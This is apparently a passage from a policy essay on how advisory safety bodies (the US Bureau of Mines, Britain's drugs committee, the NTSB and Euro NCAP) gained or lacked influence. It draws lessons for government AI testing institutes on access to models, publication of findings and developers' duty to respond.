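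- Driscoll Scanlan, the state mine inspector, campaigned for rock dusting in letters and reports to his superiors. The state simply forwarded his reports to the company, according to a book review in the Illinois Times.
- In November 1946 a federal inspector reported that the mine had no rock dusting and too much coal dust. John L. Lewis, president of the miners' union, described this report when he testified to Congress, in a recording that Past Daily's *John L. Lewis* presents.
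- A week before the explosion, federal and state inspectors each recommended safety improvements in separate reports. A company officer said later that it had been working on the recommendations but could not carry them all out "within a few days".

The Bureau's inspectors could only report what they found. In *The Federal Coal Mine Safety Act*, Forbes (1954) wrote that the 1941 law gave inspectors the right to enter mines but "no power to require compliance".

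Scanlan said that state inspectors did have the authority to close unsafe mines, but that Robert Medill, who ran the state's mines department, had forbidden them to use it. Medill resigned within a week of the explosion, "for the good of the service", according to the Evening Star's *U.S. Mines Director Resigns* (1947).

The federal government had even more power, because it was running the mine. It had taken control of much of the coal industry in 1946 and agreed a safety code with Lewis's union. The code was only a guideline in privately run mines, but at Centralia the government was responsible for following it. The conditions there broke both the code and state law. The federal coal mines administrator, N. H. Collisson, said he lacked the staff to check promptly whether mines had corrected their violations. *Inquiry Urged into Mine Disaster* reported that week that mines usually got a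 reasonable time to make repairs, and that nobody checked them again until the Bureau's next inspection.

Lewis told Congress that the government closed 518 mines after the explosion. If that is right, officials could have closed Centralia in November. He also said that only two of the 3,345 mines inspected in 1946 fully complied with the code, according to McDaniel (2016). Lewis wanted the interior secretary dismissed, so he had reason to make the figures sound bad, and a mine could fail on a minor point. Even so, when almost every mine violates the code, knowing that a mine has violated it does little to help an overworked inspector decide which to close first.

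Two other authorities could have stopped work at the mine and chose not to, so the Bureau's lack of legal powers does not fully explain the disaster. But the Bureau had studied dust explosions for longer than either of them, and it had to rely on their judgement. A year later, John Bartlow Martin's investigation of the case, subtitled "A Mine Disaster No One Stopped", filled 28 pages of Harper's magazine (Boomhower, 2018).

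### Orders to leave the mine

Congress responded to Centralia that August by passing a law to gather more information. Inspectors would report violations of federal standards to the operator and the state, and both would report how far mines had complied. Seven states did not cooperate at all. The reports received showed that operators had followed 33% of the Bureau's recommendations, about the same proportion as before. The law expired after a year.

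Yet deaths from explosions fell sharply, to 46 in 1948 and eight in 1949. *Coal-Mine Explosions and Coal-and-Metal-Mine Fires in the United States in 1949* attributes the drop to the attention operators paid to explosion hazards after 1947 and to pressure from federal and state inspectors. This is the best evidence that advice and publicity could work without enforcement. The poor compliance figures do not contradict that evidence, because they count every recommendation equally, and frightened operators may have dealt with the deadliest hazards first.

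Luck may also have played a part, since one large explosion can account for most of a year's deaths. On 21 December 1951, four years after the Centralia disaster and also in Illinois, an explosion killed 119 men at the Orient No. 2 mine in West Frankfort. Breslin reports that ineffective rock dusting was partly to blame.

The law of July 1952 let inspectors order miners out of a mine, or part of one, that was in imminent danger. An operator could face a civil penalty for defying the order or refusing to let inspectors in, but not for breaking a safety standard. Even these limited powers had quick results. In the first year, more than 1,500 mines used rock dust for the first time, more than 2,300 installed main ventilation fans and more than 1,200 gave up black powder, a particularly dangerous explosive.

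Another 1,200 mines stopped using open-flame lights. The danger had been public knowledge for 45 years, since an inquiry blamed open lamps for the 1907 explosion that killed 239 people at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania.

The law left out much of the industry by exempting surface mines and mines with fewer than 15 employees, although small mines had been the slowest to take the Bureau's advice. It also concentrated on major disasters, although falling roofs and coal had historically killed more miners than explosions, usually a few at a time. In 1966 Congress extended the law to small underground mines and let inspectors close mines over some repeated violations, but the federal rules still did not cover most causes of accidents. For those, miners had to rely on state law and an advisory code.

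### The Coal Act of 1969

When the Farmington mine exploded in November 1968, doctors were finding out how many miners had black lung, a disease caused by breathing coal dust. A Public Health Service study had found signs of it on the X-rays of 10% of working miners and 18% of former ones. The law Congress passed in December 1969 therefore covered health as well as safety. It limited the dust in underground air and provided benefits to miners disabled by the disease.

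The Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act of 1969 required four inspections a year at underground coal mines and two at surface mines. It also set fines for every violation and criminal penalties for deliberate ones, according to MSHA's *1969 federal coal mine health and safety act passed*. The Bureau of Mines had 327 coal mine inspectors in March 1970 and about 1,000 by mid-1971. By the end of 1970 it had issued 1,589 notices to operators who had not started sampling the dust in their mines.

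The law did not save lives immediately. Coal mining killed 255 people in 1970, up from 203 in 1969, but by 1973 the number was down to 132.

Metal and other non-coal mines, which came under a weaker law of 1966, offer a rough comparison. Inspectors could close those mines in some circumstances but could not impose fines, and many of the standards were only advisory. According to the Senate committee's figures, deaths per million hours worked fell by 55% in coal mines between 1969 and 1976, from 0.88 to 0.40, and by 33% in non-coal mines, from 0.49 to 0.33. The stronger coal law seems to have helped, although coal mines started with a much higher death rate, which may have been easier to reduce.

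However, the rate of disabling injuries fell by only 8% in coal mines, compared with 19% in the others. Closer inspection may have led coal operators to report injuries they would once have ignored, or the new rules may have done more to prevent deaths than broken bones, but these figures can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

### Why the Bureau lost its inspectors

The Bureau held its full enforcement powers for less than four years. In 1973 the interior secretary moved them, along with about half of the Bureau's staff and facilities, to a new agency within his department, while the Bureau kept its research.

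The Bureau also existed to help the mining industry produce more, and its original seal included both "safety" and "efficiency". When it could only give advice, the two aims were often compatible, since a safer explosive could also be a better one. Enforcement made the conflict harder to avoid, because an inspector who closes a mine stops production. A White House memo from the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library (1976) says the new agency was meant to separate safety enforcement from the Bureau's energy development work.

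Three disasters in 1972 had added to the pressure. A dam of mining waste burst at Buffalo Creek and killed 125 people, at a time when the enforcement agency doubted its authority over such dams. Smoke and gas from a fire killed 91 miners in the Sunshine silver mine in Idaho, and nine more died in a coal mine fire at Blacksville. Only some of the failings involved a conflict of interest, and better separation from the industry would not have settled whether the law covered dams like the one at Buffalo Creek.

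In March 1976, two methane explosions at the Scotia mine killed 23 miners and three federal inspectors. The new enforcement agency had failed to detect and deal with the mine's chronically poor ventilation. The Senate committee complained that operators found it cheaper to pay small fines than to make their mines safe. It also saw a "basic conflict in the missions of the Department", which had pursued maximum production for years. The committee concluded that the Labor Department should enforce the law because its sole duty was to protect workers.

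On 20 June 1977 the Senate voted 58 to 25 against leaving mine safety enforcement with the Interior Department, according to Voteview's *95th Congress > Senate > Vote 226*. The act that followed created the Mine Safety and Health Administration inside the Labor Department and put coal and other mines under one law.

Congress objected to having the same department promote mining and police it. It did not conclude that scientists make bad inspectors. The Bureau continued its safety research until it closed in 1996, when another federal research institute took over the work.

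### Britain's committee on drugs

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when women took it during pregnancy, came off the British market in December 1961. Companies had faced few obstacles to selling new medicines in the 1950s, according to *A historical argument for regulatory failure in the case of Primodos*, a history of hormone pregnancy tests. They did not have to satisfy any independent body that a drug was safe or that it worked. Social Audit, a British research group, quotes an opposition politician saying in 1963 that Parliament and the public had "suddenly woke up" to this.

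In April 1963 an official advisory group recommended an expert Committee on Safety of Drugs. The health ministers accepted, and a government spokesman explained the scheme to the House of Lords in an exchange recorded in Hansard (1963). It had three stages:

1. Before a company tried a new drug on patients, the committee would advise on whether the company had tested it adequately for poisonous effects.
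2. Before the drug went on general sale, the committee would advise on whether the trials in patients were adequate.
3. After the launch, the committee would collect reports of harmful effects.

The ministers invited Sir Derrick Dunlop, an Edinburgh professor, to chair the committee, and Hansard (1963) names three other professors as the first members. The committee began reviewing drugs in 1964. Its members were unpaid practising doctors, supported by a small paid staff of doctors and pharmacists. The committee judged evidence from companies and did not run the tests itself, so a fairly small group could cover the whole country.

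The committee's decisions had "no legal force whatsoever", according to The Spectator's 1966 article *Living with Drugs*. But the industry had promised, through its trade associations, to submit new products to the committee and accept its decisions. This gave the committee almost a power to block new products, as long as companies kept their promise, and The Spectator reported that they had kept it ever since.

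That is strong praise but not very precise evidence. The Spectator did not say how many drugs companies had submitted, how many the committee had turned down or whether a few small firms had stayed out of the scheme. The Office of Health Economics later wrote, in its publisher's introduction to a study by Hartley and Maynard (1982), that the voluntary scheme "operated effectively". The Office was a research body founded by the drug industry, which had an interest in lighter regulation. But the two accounts agree, and doctors would probably have noticed a new drug sold without the committee's approval.

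### Why Parliament passed a law anyway

Ministers had never meant the voluntary scheme to be permanent. Two members of the advisory group, the MP Sir Hugh Linstead and a Mr Grosset, had dissented from its report because they thought a voluntary scheme would not meet the need. The government disagreed, but it told the Lords that it was already reviewing drug law with a view to legislation. It argued that a law on such a complicated subject would take time and that drug safety should not wait for it.

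A new Labour government appointed another committee, under Lord Sainsbury, in May 1965, and it reported in September 1967. The Medicines Act followed in 1968. It therefore completed a plan that two governments had pursued for five years, and was not a response to companies defying Dunlop's committee.

It also went further than the voluntary scheme by requiring a company to get a certificate before testing a drug on people and a licence before selling it, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases. Regulators would consider whether a drug was effective as well as safe. A drug that is safe but useless can still harm patients by taking the place of a better one.

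Britain gave the legal power to a government department and kept independent experts to advise it. The UK Government's *Medicines (Committee on Safety of Medicines) Order 1970* (1970) established a successor to Dunlop's committee, this time under the Act. In 1971 the health department formed a Medicines Division, which had full-time scientists to examine companies' data and could approve or refuse a new drug.

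The Act applied only to new drugs, so thousands of older ones stayed in use without review, including Primodos, a hormone pregnancy test that campaigners later blamed for birth defects. The health department began reviewing the older drugs only in 1975, after a European directive, and finished in 1990.

The economists Hartley and Maynard surveyed the industry in 1980 and reported that compulsion had also delayed clinical trials. They even discussed returning to a voluntary scheme. Their case deserves to be taken seriously, because delaying a good drug harms the patients who need it. But the government later reduced the delays substantially by exempting suitable trials from the need for a certificate, which shows that a government can remove an unnecessary delay without giving up its power to refuse a dangerous drug.

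*Orphans in the Market* finds that the British government kept a cooperative relationship with domestic manufacturers throughout these changes. In American debates about slow drug approvals, people cited Britain as a flexible alternative. An industry can therefore keep cooperating with government under a licensing law, at least when the two have already worked together for several years.

### What made the difference

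These two histories cannot show how often advisory bodies gain legal powers, because both were chosen as cases where the body's work led to such powers. They are also an imperfect guide to AI, since neither body tested software. A licensed drug keeps the same formula and a mine stays where it is, whereas a developer can change a model overnight or run it from another country. Mining and medicine also differed in several ways, so it is hard to tell which difference explains why one industry accepted advice and the other mostly ignored it.

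The number of companies probably mattered a great deal. Dunlop's committee needed the cooperation of the firms that launched new drugs, while the Bureau had to persuade the operators of thousands of mines. The Bureau's work on explosives supports this explanation, because it lacked power over both manufacturers and mines but did better with the few manufacturers. It tested explosives for use in gassy or dusty mines and published a list of those it considered safe enough. In 1912 alone, it ran more than 10,000 tests and added 32 products to the list, so manufacturers were evidently willing to take part. But mines were slow to switch to the approved products, which made up about 10% of the explosives used in coal mines in 1910. Breslin's dates for when their share passed half range from about 1929 to 1940.

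Numbers do not explain everything, however. Centralia was not a tiny mine, and its owners had received repeated, specific advice.

The National Health Service may have helped the British committee, because it paid for most prescription medicines and a company that ignored the committee would have risked losing its best customer. Doctors had leverage too, because companies needed them to run trials and prescribe drugs, and the medical profession had promised to cooperate with the scheme. Coal buyers had no comparable influence. Coal from a dusty mine burned as well as coal from a safe one, so an operator who neglected rock dusting saved money and lost no sales.

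But control over an industry is useful only if someone uses it. In 1946 and 1947 the American government had more control over coal mines than the health service ever had over drug companies, yet it let the Centralia mine stay open.

Industry discipline is harder to separate from the other explanations. British manufacturers made their promise together, so a company that kept it had less reason to worry about rivals rushing untested drugs to market. American coal operators made no similar promise to follow the Bureau's recommendations. Such a promise would have been hard to enforce with so many small mines competing on price.

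The most persuasive explanation for the drug companies' cooperation is that they expected a law. According to The Spectator (1970), it was obvious to them that the government would have to legislate if they defied the committee. Ministers had said publicly that they were preparing to do so anyway. By cooperating, companies could hope for a law based on a system they already knew, and they avoided giving ministers a reason to hurry and to be strict.

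Mine operators had much less to fear for most of the Bureau's history. Congress had denied the Bureau authority in its founding act, kept that restriction for three decades and then, when it gave inspectors the right to enter mines, promised that this was not regulation. The exception was the years just after Centralia, when operators had good reason to expect tougher laws. Deaths from explosions fell in those years, before inspectors had any power to close a private mine. But Congress let its temporary standards expire in 1948 and passed nothing stronger until after West Frankfort.

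The expectation of a law can therefore produce some of the compliance that the law itself would, but probably not indefinitely. If British ministers had dropped their plan for a law in 1965, the drug companies might have gone on submitting their products out of habit, or because doctors demanded it. The first unfavourable decision on an expensive drug would have tested whether its maker was still willing to comply.

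## Advisory bodies that never became regulators: accident investigation and crash tests

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has investigated American transport accidents since 1967 but has never had the power to order safety improvements. Euro NCAP, a European crash-testing programme, has rated cars since 1997 with no legal power over carmakers. Unlike the Bureau of Mines, neither has become an enforcer, but both have changed the industries they examine.

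### How the NTSB works

Congress first placed the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation as an independent agency. In 1974 it moved the board out, reasoning that an accident investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other federal agencies, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*. The president nominates the board's five members and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. The board sends its budget requests to Congress and the president at the same time, and no other agency can require advance approval of its testimony. AISI and CAISI, which sit inside government departments, have no comparable protection.

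Title 49 of the U.S. Code lets the board subpoena witnesses and evidence from anywhere in the country, and the courts can enforce its subpoenas. Most of the records it collects are available to the public on request. Trade secrets have more protection, but the board can publish them to protect health and safety after giving the owner a chance to comment.

Once investigators know why an accident happened, the NTSB writes recommendations to whoever could prevent the next one, such as a regulator, a manufacturer or an airline. Its *Responding to our Safety Recommendations* tells recipients that the board "can only make recommendations and advocate for their prompt enactment." The board also hears appeals from pilots and mariners who face losing their licences, so it can overturn some of a regulator's penalties, but it cannot write safety rules.

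Under the U.S. Code, the transportation secretary must tell the board within 90 days whether the department will adopt a recommendation fully, partly or not at all. The reply must include a timetable for anything the department accepts and reasons for anything it refuses. The board posts the recommendations and replies online. A department order of July 2026, DOT (2026), allows only 30 days for urgent recommendations. The board asks companies to reply on the same schedule, but this part of the law does not require them to.

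### What an 82% acceptance rate means

Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the NTSB has closed. The figure for the Bureau of Mines in the 1940s was 35%, but the two were measured differently. The NTSB keeps a recommendation open until it is satisfied or gives up, which usually takes several years, so its recipients have longer to comply.

The NTSB decides whether its own recommendations have succeeded. Its *Status Explanation* counts a recommendation as a success if the recipient does what the board asked, does more, or meets the same objective in another way. A recommendation fails if the recipient never replies, or if it disagrees and the board concludes that further argument is pointless. The board has a separate category for cases in which the recipient convinces it that the recommendation was a mistake.

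The 82% rate excludes open recommendations, however long the recipient has resisted them. At the end of 2025, the board was dissatisfied with how the transportation department's agencies and the Coast Guard had responded to 197 open recommendations. Counting all 197 as refusals would lower the rate only to about 81%.

A bigger weakness is that the rate covers nearly six decades and gives every recommendation equal weight. Even if recipients had refused all 125 recommendations that the annual report lists as closed in 2025, the rate would have fallen by less than one percentage point. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009) shows that the rate stayed between 80.5% and 82.5% for two decades. The rate is therefore a poor guide to how any one regulator behaves now. In 2025 the board closed 15 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates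 air safety, and judged the response to six of them unacceptable.

*Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the FAA had received since 2000 had ended in an unacceptable response or in a new recommendation after a later crash. That may overstate the number of refusals, since the board sometimes replaces a recommendation with a better one. One of the serious unresolved cases began in 2016, when the board asked the FAA to require flight data recorders, and monitoring of what they record, on all charter and air taxi flights. The board has repeated the request five times, after crashes that killed at least 19 people, including the basketball player Kobe Bryant. A recorder might not have saved any of them, but monitoring can reveal dangerous flying before it causes a crash.

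### A warning system the FAA did not require

On 29 January 2025 an Army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. Aircraft in much of American airspace must broadcast their positions using a system called ADS-B Out. A companion system, ADS-B In, receives these broadcasts and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. The National Transportation Safety Board had repeatedly recommended that the Federal Aviation Administration require ADS-B In, but the FAA had not done so.

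Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said ADS-B In could have alerted the jet's pilot 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. By September 2026 the FAA had still not agreed to require ADS-B In, according to *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026). Its administrator had said in July that the agency could go ahead without Congress but would prefer direction from lawmakers. The board rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 replies to its recommendations after the accident.

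Congress was slow too. The Senate unanimously passed a bill in December 2025, but it fell one vote short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure in the House. The House passed a different bill in April. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that congressional leaders announced a compromise on 7 December 2026 that would require ADS-B In by the end of 2031. That deadline would fall almost seven years after the collision, and both chambers still have to pass the compromise and the president has to sign it.

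The government dealt with another part of the problem much faster. In March 2025, less than six weeks after the accident, the board warned that helicopters on one route were flying too close to planes using one of the airport's runways. The transportation secretary immediately acted on its urgent recommendations to move the helicopters, which costs far less than equipping thousands of aircraft.

Cost is a legitimate reason for a regulator to hesitate, so some refusals may be sensible. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the FAA, told Featherston and colleagues that the agency has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, while the NTSB can recommend whatever it thinks would make flying safer. The law still makes the department publicly give its reasons for refusing, so the board, Congress and bereaved families can challenge them.

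### Keeping the investigator separate from the regulator

One argument for separation is that an investigator must be free to blame the regulator. After the Washington collision, the NTSB found that the FAA had allowed helicopters close to the airport without safeguards to separate them from planes, and had failed to act on recommendations to move them. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in 2024, the board blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its workers, but said the FAA's ineffective enforcement had contributed. Had the FAA run these investigations, its staff would have had to criticize their own colleagues. Congress had a similar worry about the Interior Department when it moved mine safety enforcement elsewhere.

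Separation may also encourage witnesses to speak freely. An engineer who admits a mistake to an investigator has less to fear if the investigator cannot fine anyone. U.S. law also bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages and limits the use of cockpit recordings. This protection is incomplete, because a victim's lawyer can look for other evidence and the FAA can still punish a violation.

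It is hard to measure how much more witnesses say as a result, but companies do cooperate with the board. In 2025 its work led to 356 "safety actions", which are improvements that organisations make without a formal recommendation. After a light rail vehicle hit the end of the track in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the local transit authority worked with investigators and cut the speed limit for trains approaching the last station from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The board could have subpoenaed these organisations, so compulsory access doesn't have to make companies secretive, although a company that has just had an accident has its own reasons to look helpful.

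Enforcement duties can also distort what an investigator looks for. An agency that has to prove a violation will concentrate on who broke which rule, and may overlook dangers the FAA had allowed, such as the helicopter route near the airport. An agency that would have to defend a costly new rule may be reluctant to recommend one. The NTSB can recommend the best remedy and leave the FAA to explain any objection to its cost.

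These are good reasons not to give AISI the enforcement powers that some campaigners have proposed. They are also reasons to have a separate regulator, which Britain lacks for AI models. When the NTSB finds a dangerous fault in an aircraft, it can write to a regulator with the power to ground it, but AISI has no equivalent regulator to write to about a dangerous fault in a model.

Defenders of the British arrangement could point out that the NTSB often persuades companies directly. In 2022 a seaplane crashed in Washington state, killing all ten people on board, because a missing lock ring had allowed part of its controls to come apart. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations*, the manufacturer, De Havilland Canada, rewrote its maintenance manual so that mechanics would replace the ring each time they repaired or dismantled that part. But the board had also sent recommendations to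 the American and Canadian aviation regulators, so the company had reason to expect that they might order changes if it made none itself.

### How Euro NCAP changed cars

Euro NCAP is a consortium of European agencies that publishes crash-test results for car buyers. Cars already had to meet legal safety standards, but buyers could not easily tell which of two legal cars would protect its occupants better. Testers do not need the maker's permission, because they can buy any car on sale.

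In the main tests, a car hit a barrier at 40 miles per hour with 40% of its front, and a trolley struck the driver's side of a stationary car at 30 miles per hour. Euro NCAP combined the results into a rating of up to four stars. The AA, a British motoring organisation, reports that the first tests covered seven small cars. The Ford Fiesta did best with three stars. The Rover 100 got one, which can't have helped its sales, and Rover stopped selling it within months. The company may have been planning to drop it anyway because it was an old design.

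Manufacturers attacked Euro NCAP's crash tests and said it was "impossible" for a car to earn four stars, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four stars, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). Five months is probably too short to redesign a car, so the result shows that the standard was achievable, but not that the tests made Volvo build a safer car.

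Renault is better evidence that ratings changed designs. evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20* says that the company made safety a priority after its Laguna earned a disappointing three stars. In 2001 a later Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, a rating Euro NCAP had added by then. The European Commission notes that the small Renault Modus also earned five stars in 2004, after critics had suggested that this was too much to expect of a small car. AI developers may also say that a proposed safety standard is impossible to meet. Sometimes they will be right, as the security experts probably were about safeguards that nobody could ever bypass, but the carmakers' objections show why someone should test the claim.

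Higher ratings are useful only if they reflect what happens in real crashes. *Relationship between Vehicle Safety Ratings and Drivers’ Injury Severity* reviews the evidence. Lie and Tingvall studied collisions between two vehicles and found that the risk of severe or fatal injury differed significantly between cars with different Euro NCAP ratings, but the risk of minor injury did not. This is what one would hope for from tests that simulate serious crashes. Studying two-car collisions helps make the comparison fair because both cars are in the same crash, but such studies cannot easily separate the effect of design from other differences, such as the cars' weight or the occupants' ages.

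The evidence for pedestrians came later. A German study, *Real-world car-to-pedestrian-crash data from an urban centre*, said it was unclear whether laboratory results applied to real collisions, but Strandroth and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, found that pedestrians suffered less severe injuries when the car that hit them had a better pedestrian rating. Some manufacturers remained sceptical of the programme as a whole. According to *More one way crush bug*, Volvo, which had made the first four-star car, thought the tests might mislead the public.

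### Who would use a rating for AI models?

AISI and CAISI could copy part of Euro NCAP's approach now. They can test any model that is on sale or free to download, and could publish a simple rating of its safeguards. But capability tests need versions without safeguards, which AISI and CAISI could not buy, and a developer could close a tester's account. Each rating would also need a version number and an early expiry date.

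Safety ratings for AI models would probably influence buyers more when the faults hurt the customer, such as an agent that leaks a company's data. Unlike a five-star car, which protects the buyer's own family, a model with strong safeguards against hacking mostly protects strangers. A criminal would prefer a model with a bad rating. Euro NCAP had the same difficulty with pedestrian protection, since the people it protects don't choose the car. No car scored more than two points in the first pedestrian tests, which suggests that makers had given little thought to people outside the car. For dangers to people other than the customer, large buyers such as governments and hospitals would have to insist on a good rating.

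### Three conditions for effective advice

The NTSB and Euro NCAP can both examine what they need without the company's consent and publish what they find. Someone who reads the findings can act on them. The table compares the two AI testing bodies with the NTSB and Euro NCAP on each of these conditions.

| Condition | NTSB | Euro NCAP | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed access | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, to cars on sale | Only to public models | Only to public models |
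| Guaranteed publication | Yes, by law | Yes, it issues its own ratings | No, it chooses what to release | No, most evaluations are unpublished |
| Someone able to act | Regulators and Congress | Car buyers | Nobody who can stop a release | The Commerce Department, on disputed legal grounds |

Meeting these conditions does not guarantee success, as the Centralia explosion showed. Not every condition is essential, either, since Britain's drugs committee managed without guaranteed access.

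Publication would be the easiest of the three to improve. Parliament or Congress could adapt for AI developers the rule that makes the transportation secretary reply to the NTSB within 90 days. A developer would have to say in writing whether and when it would fix each serious flaw, and explain any refusal. The deadline would have to be shorter than 90 days, because a developer might replace its product within months. The testers would also have to withhold technical details until the flaw was fixed. If a developer launched a model with a known flaw, the testers would tell the public about the flaw and the developer's reasons for going ahead, though the duty would not give anyone the power to block the release.
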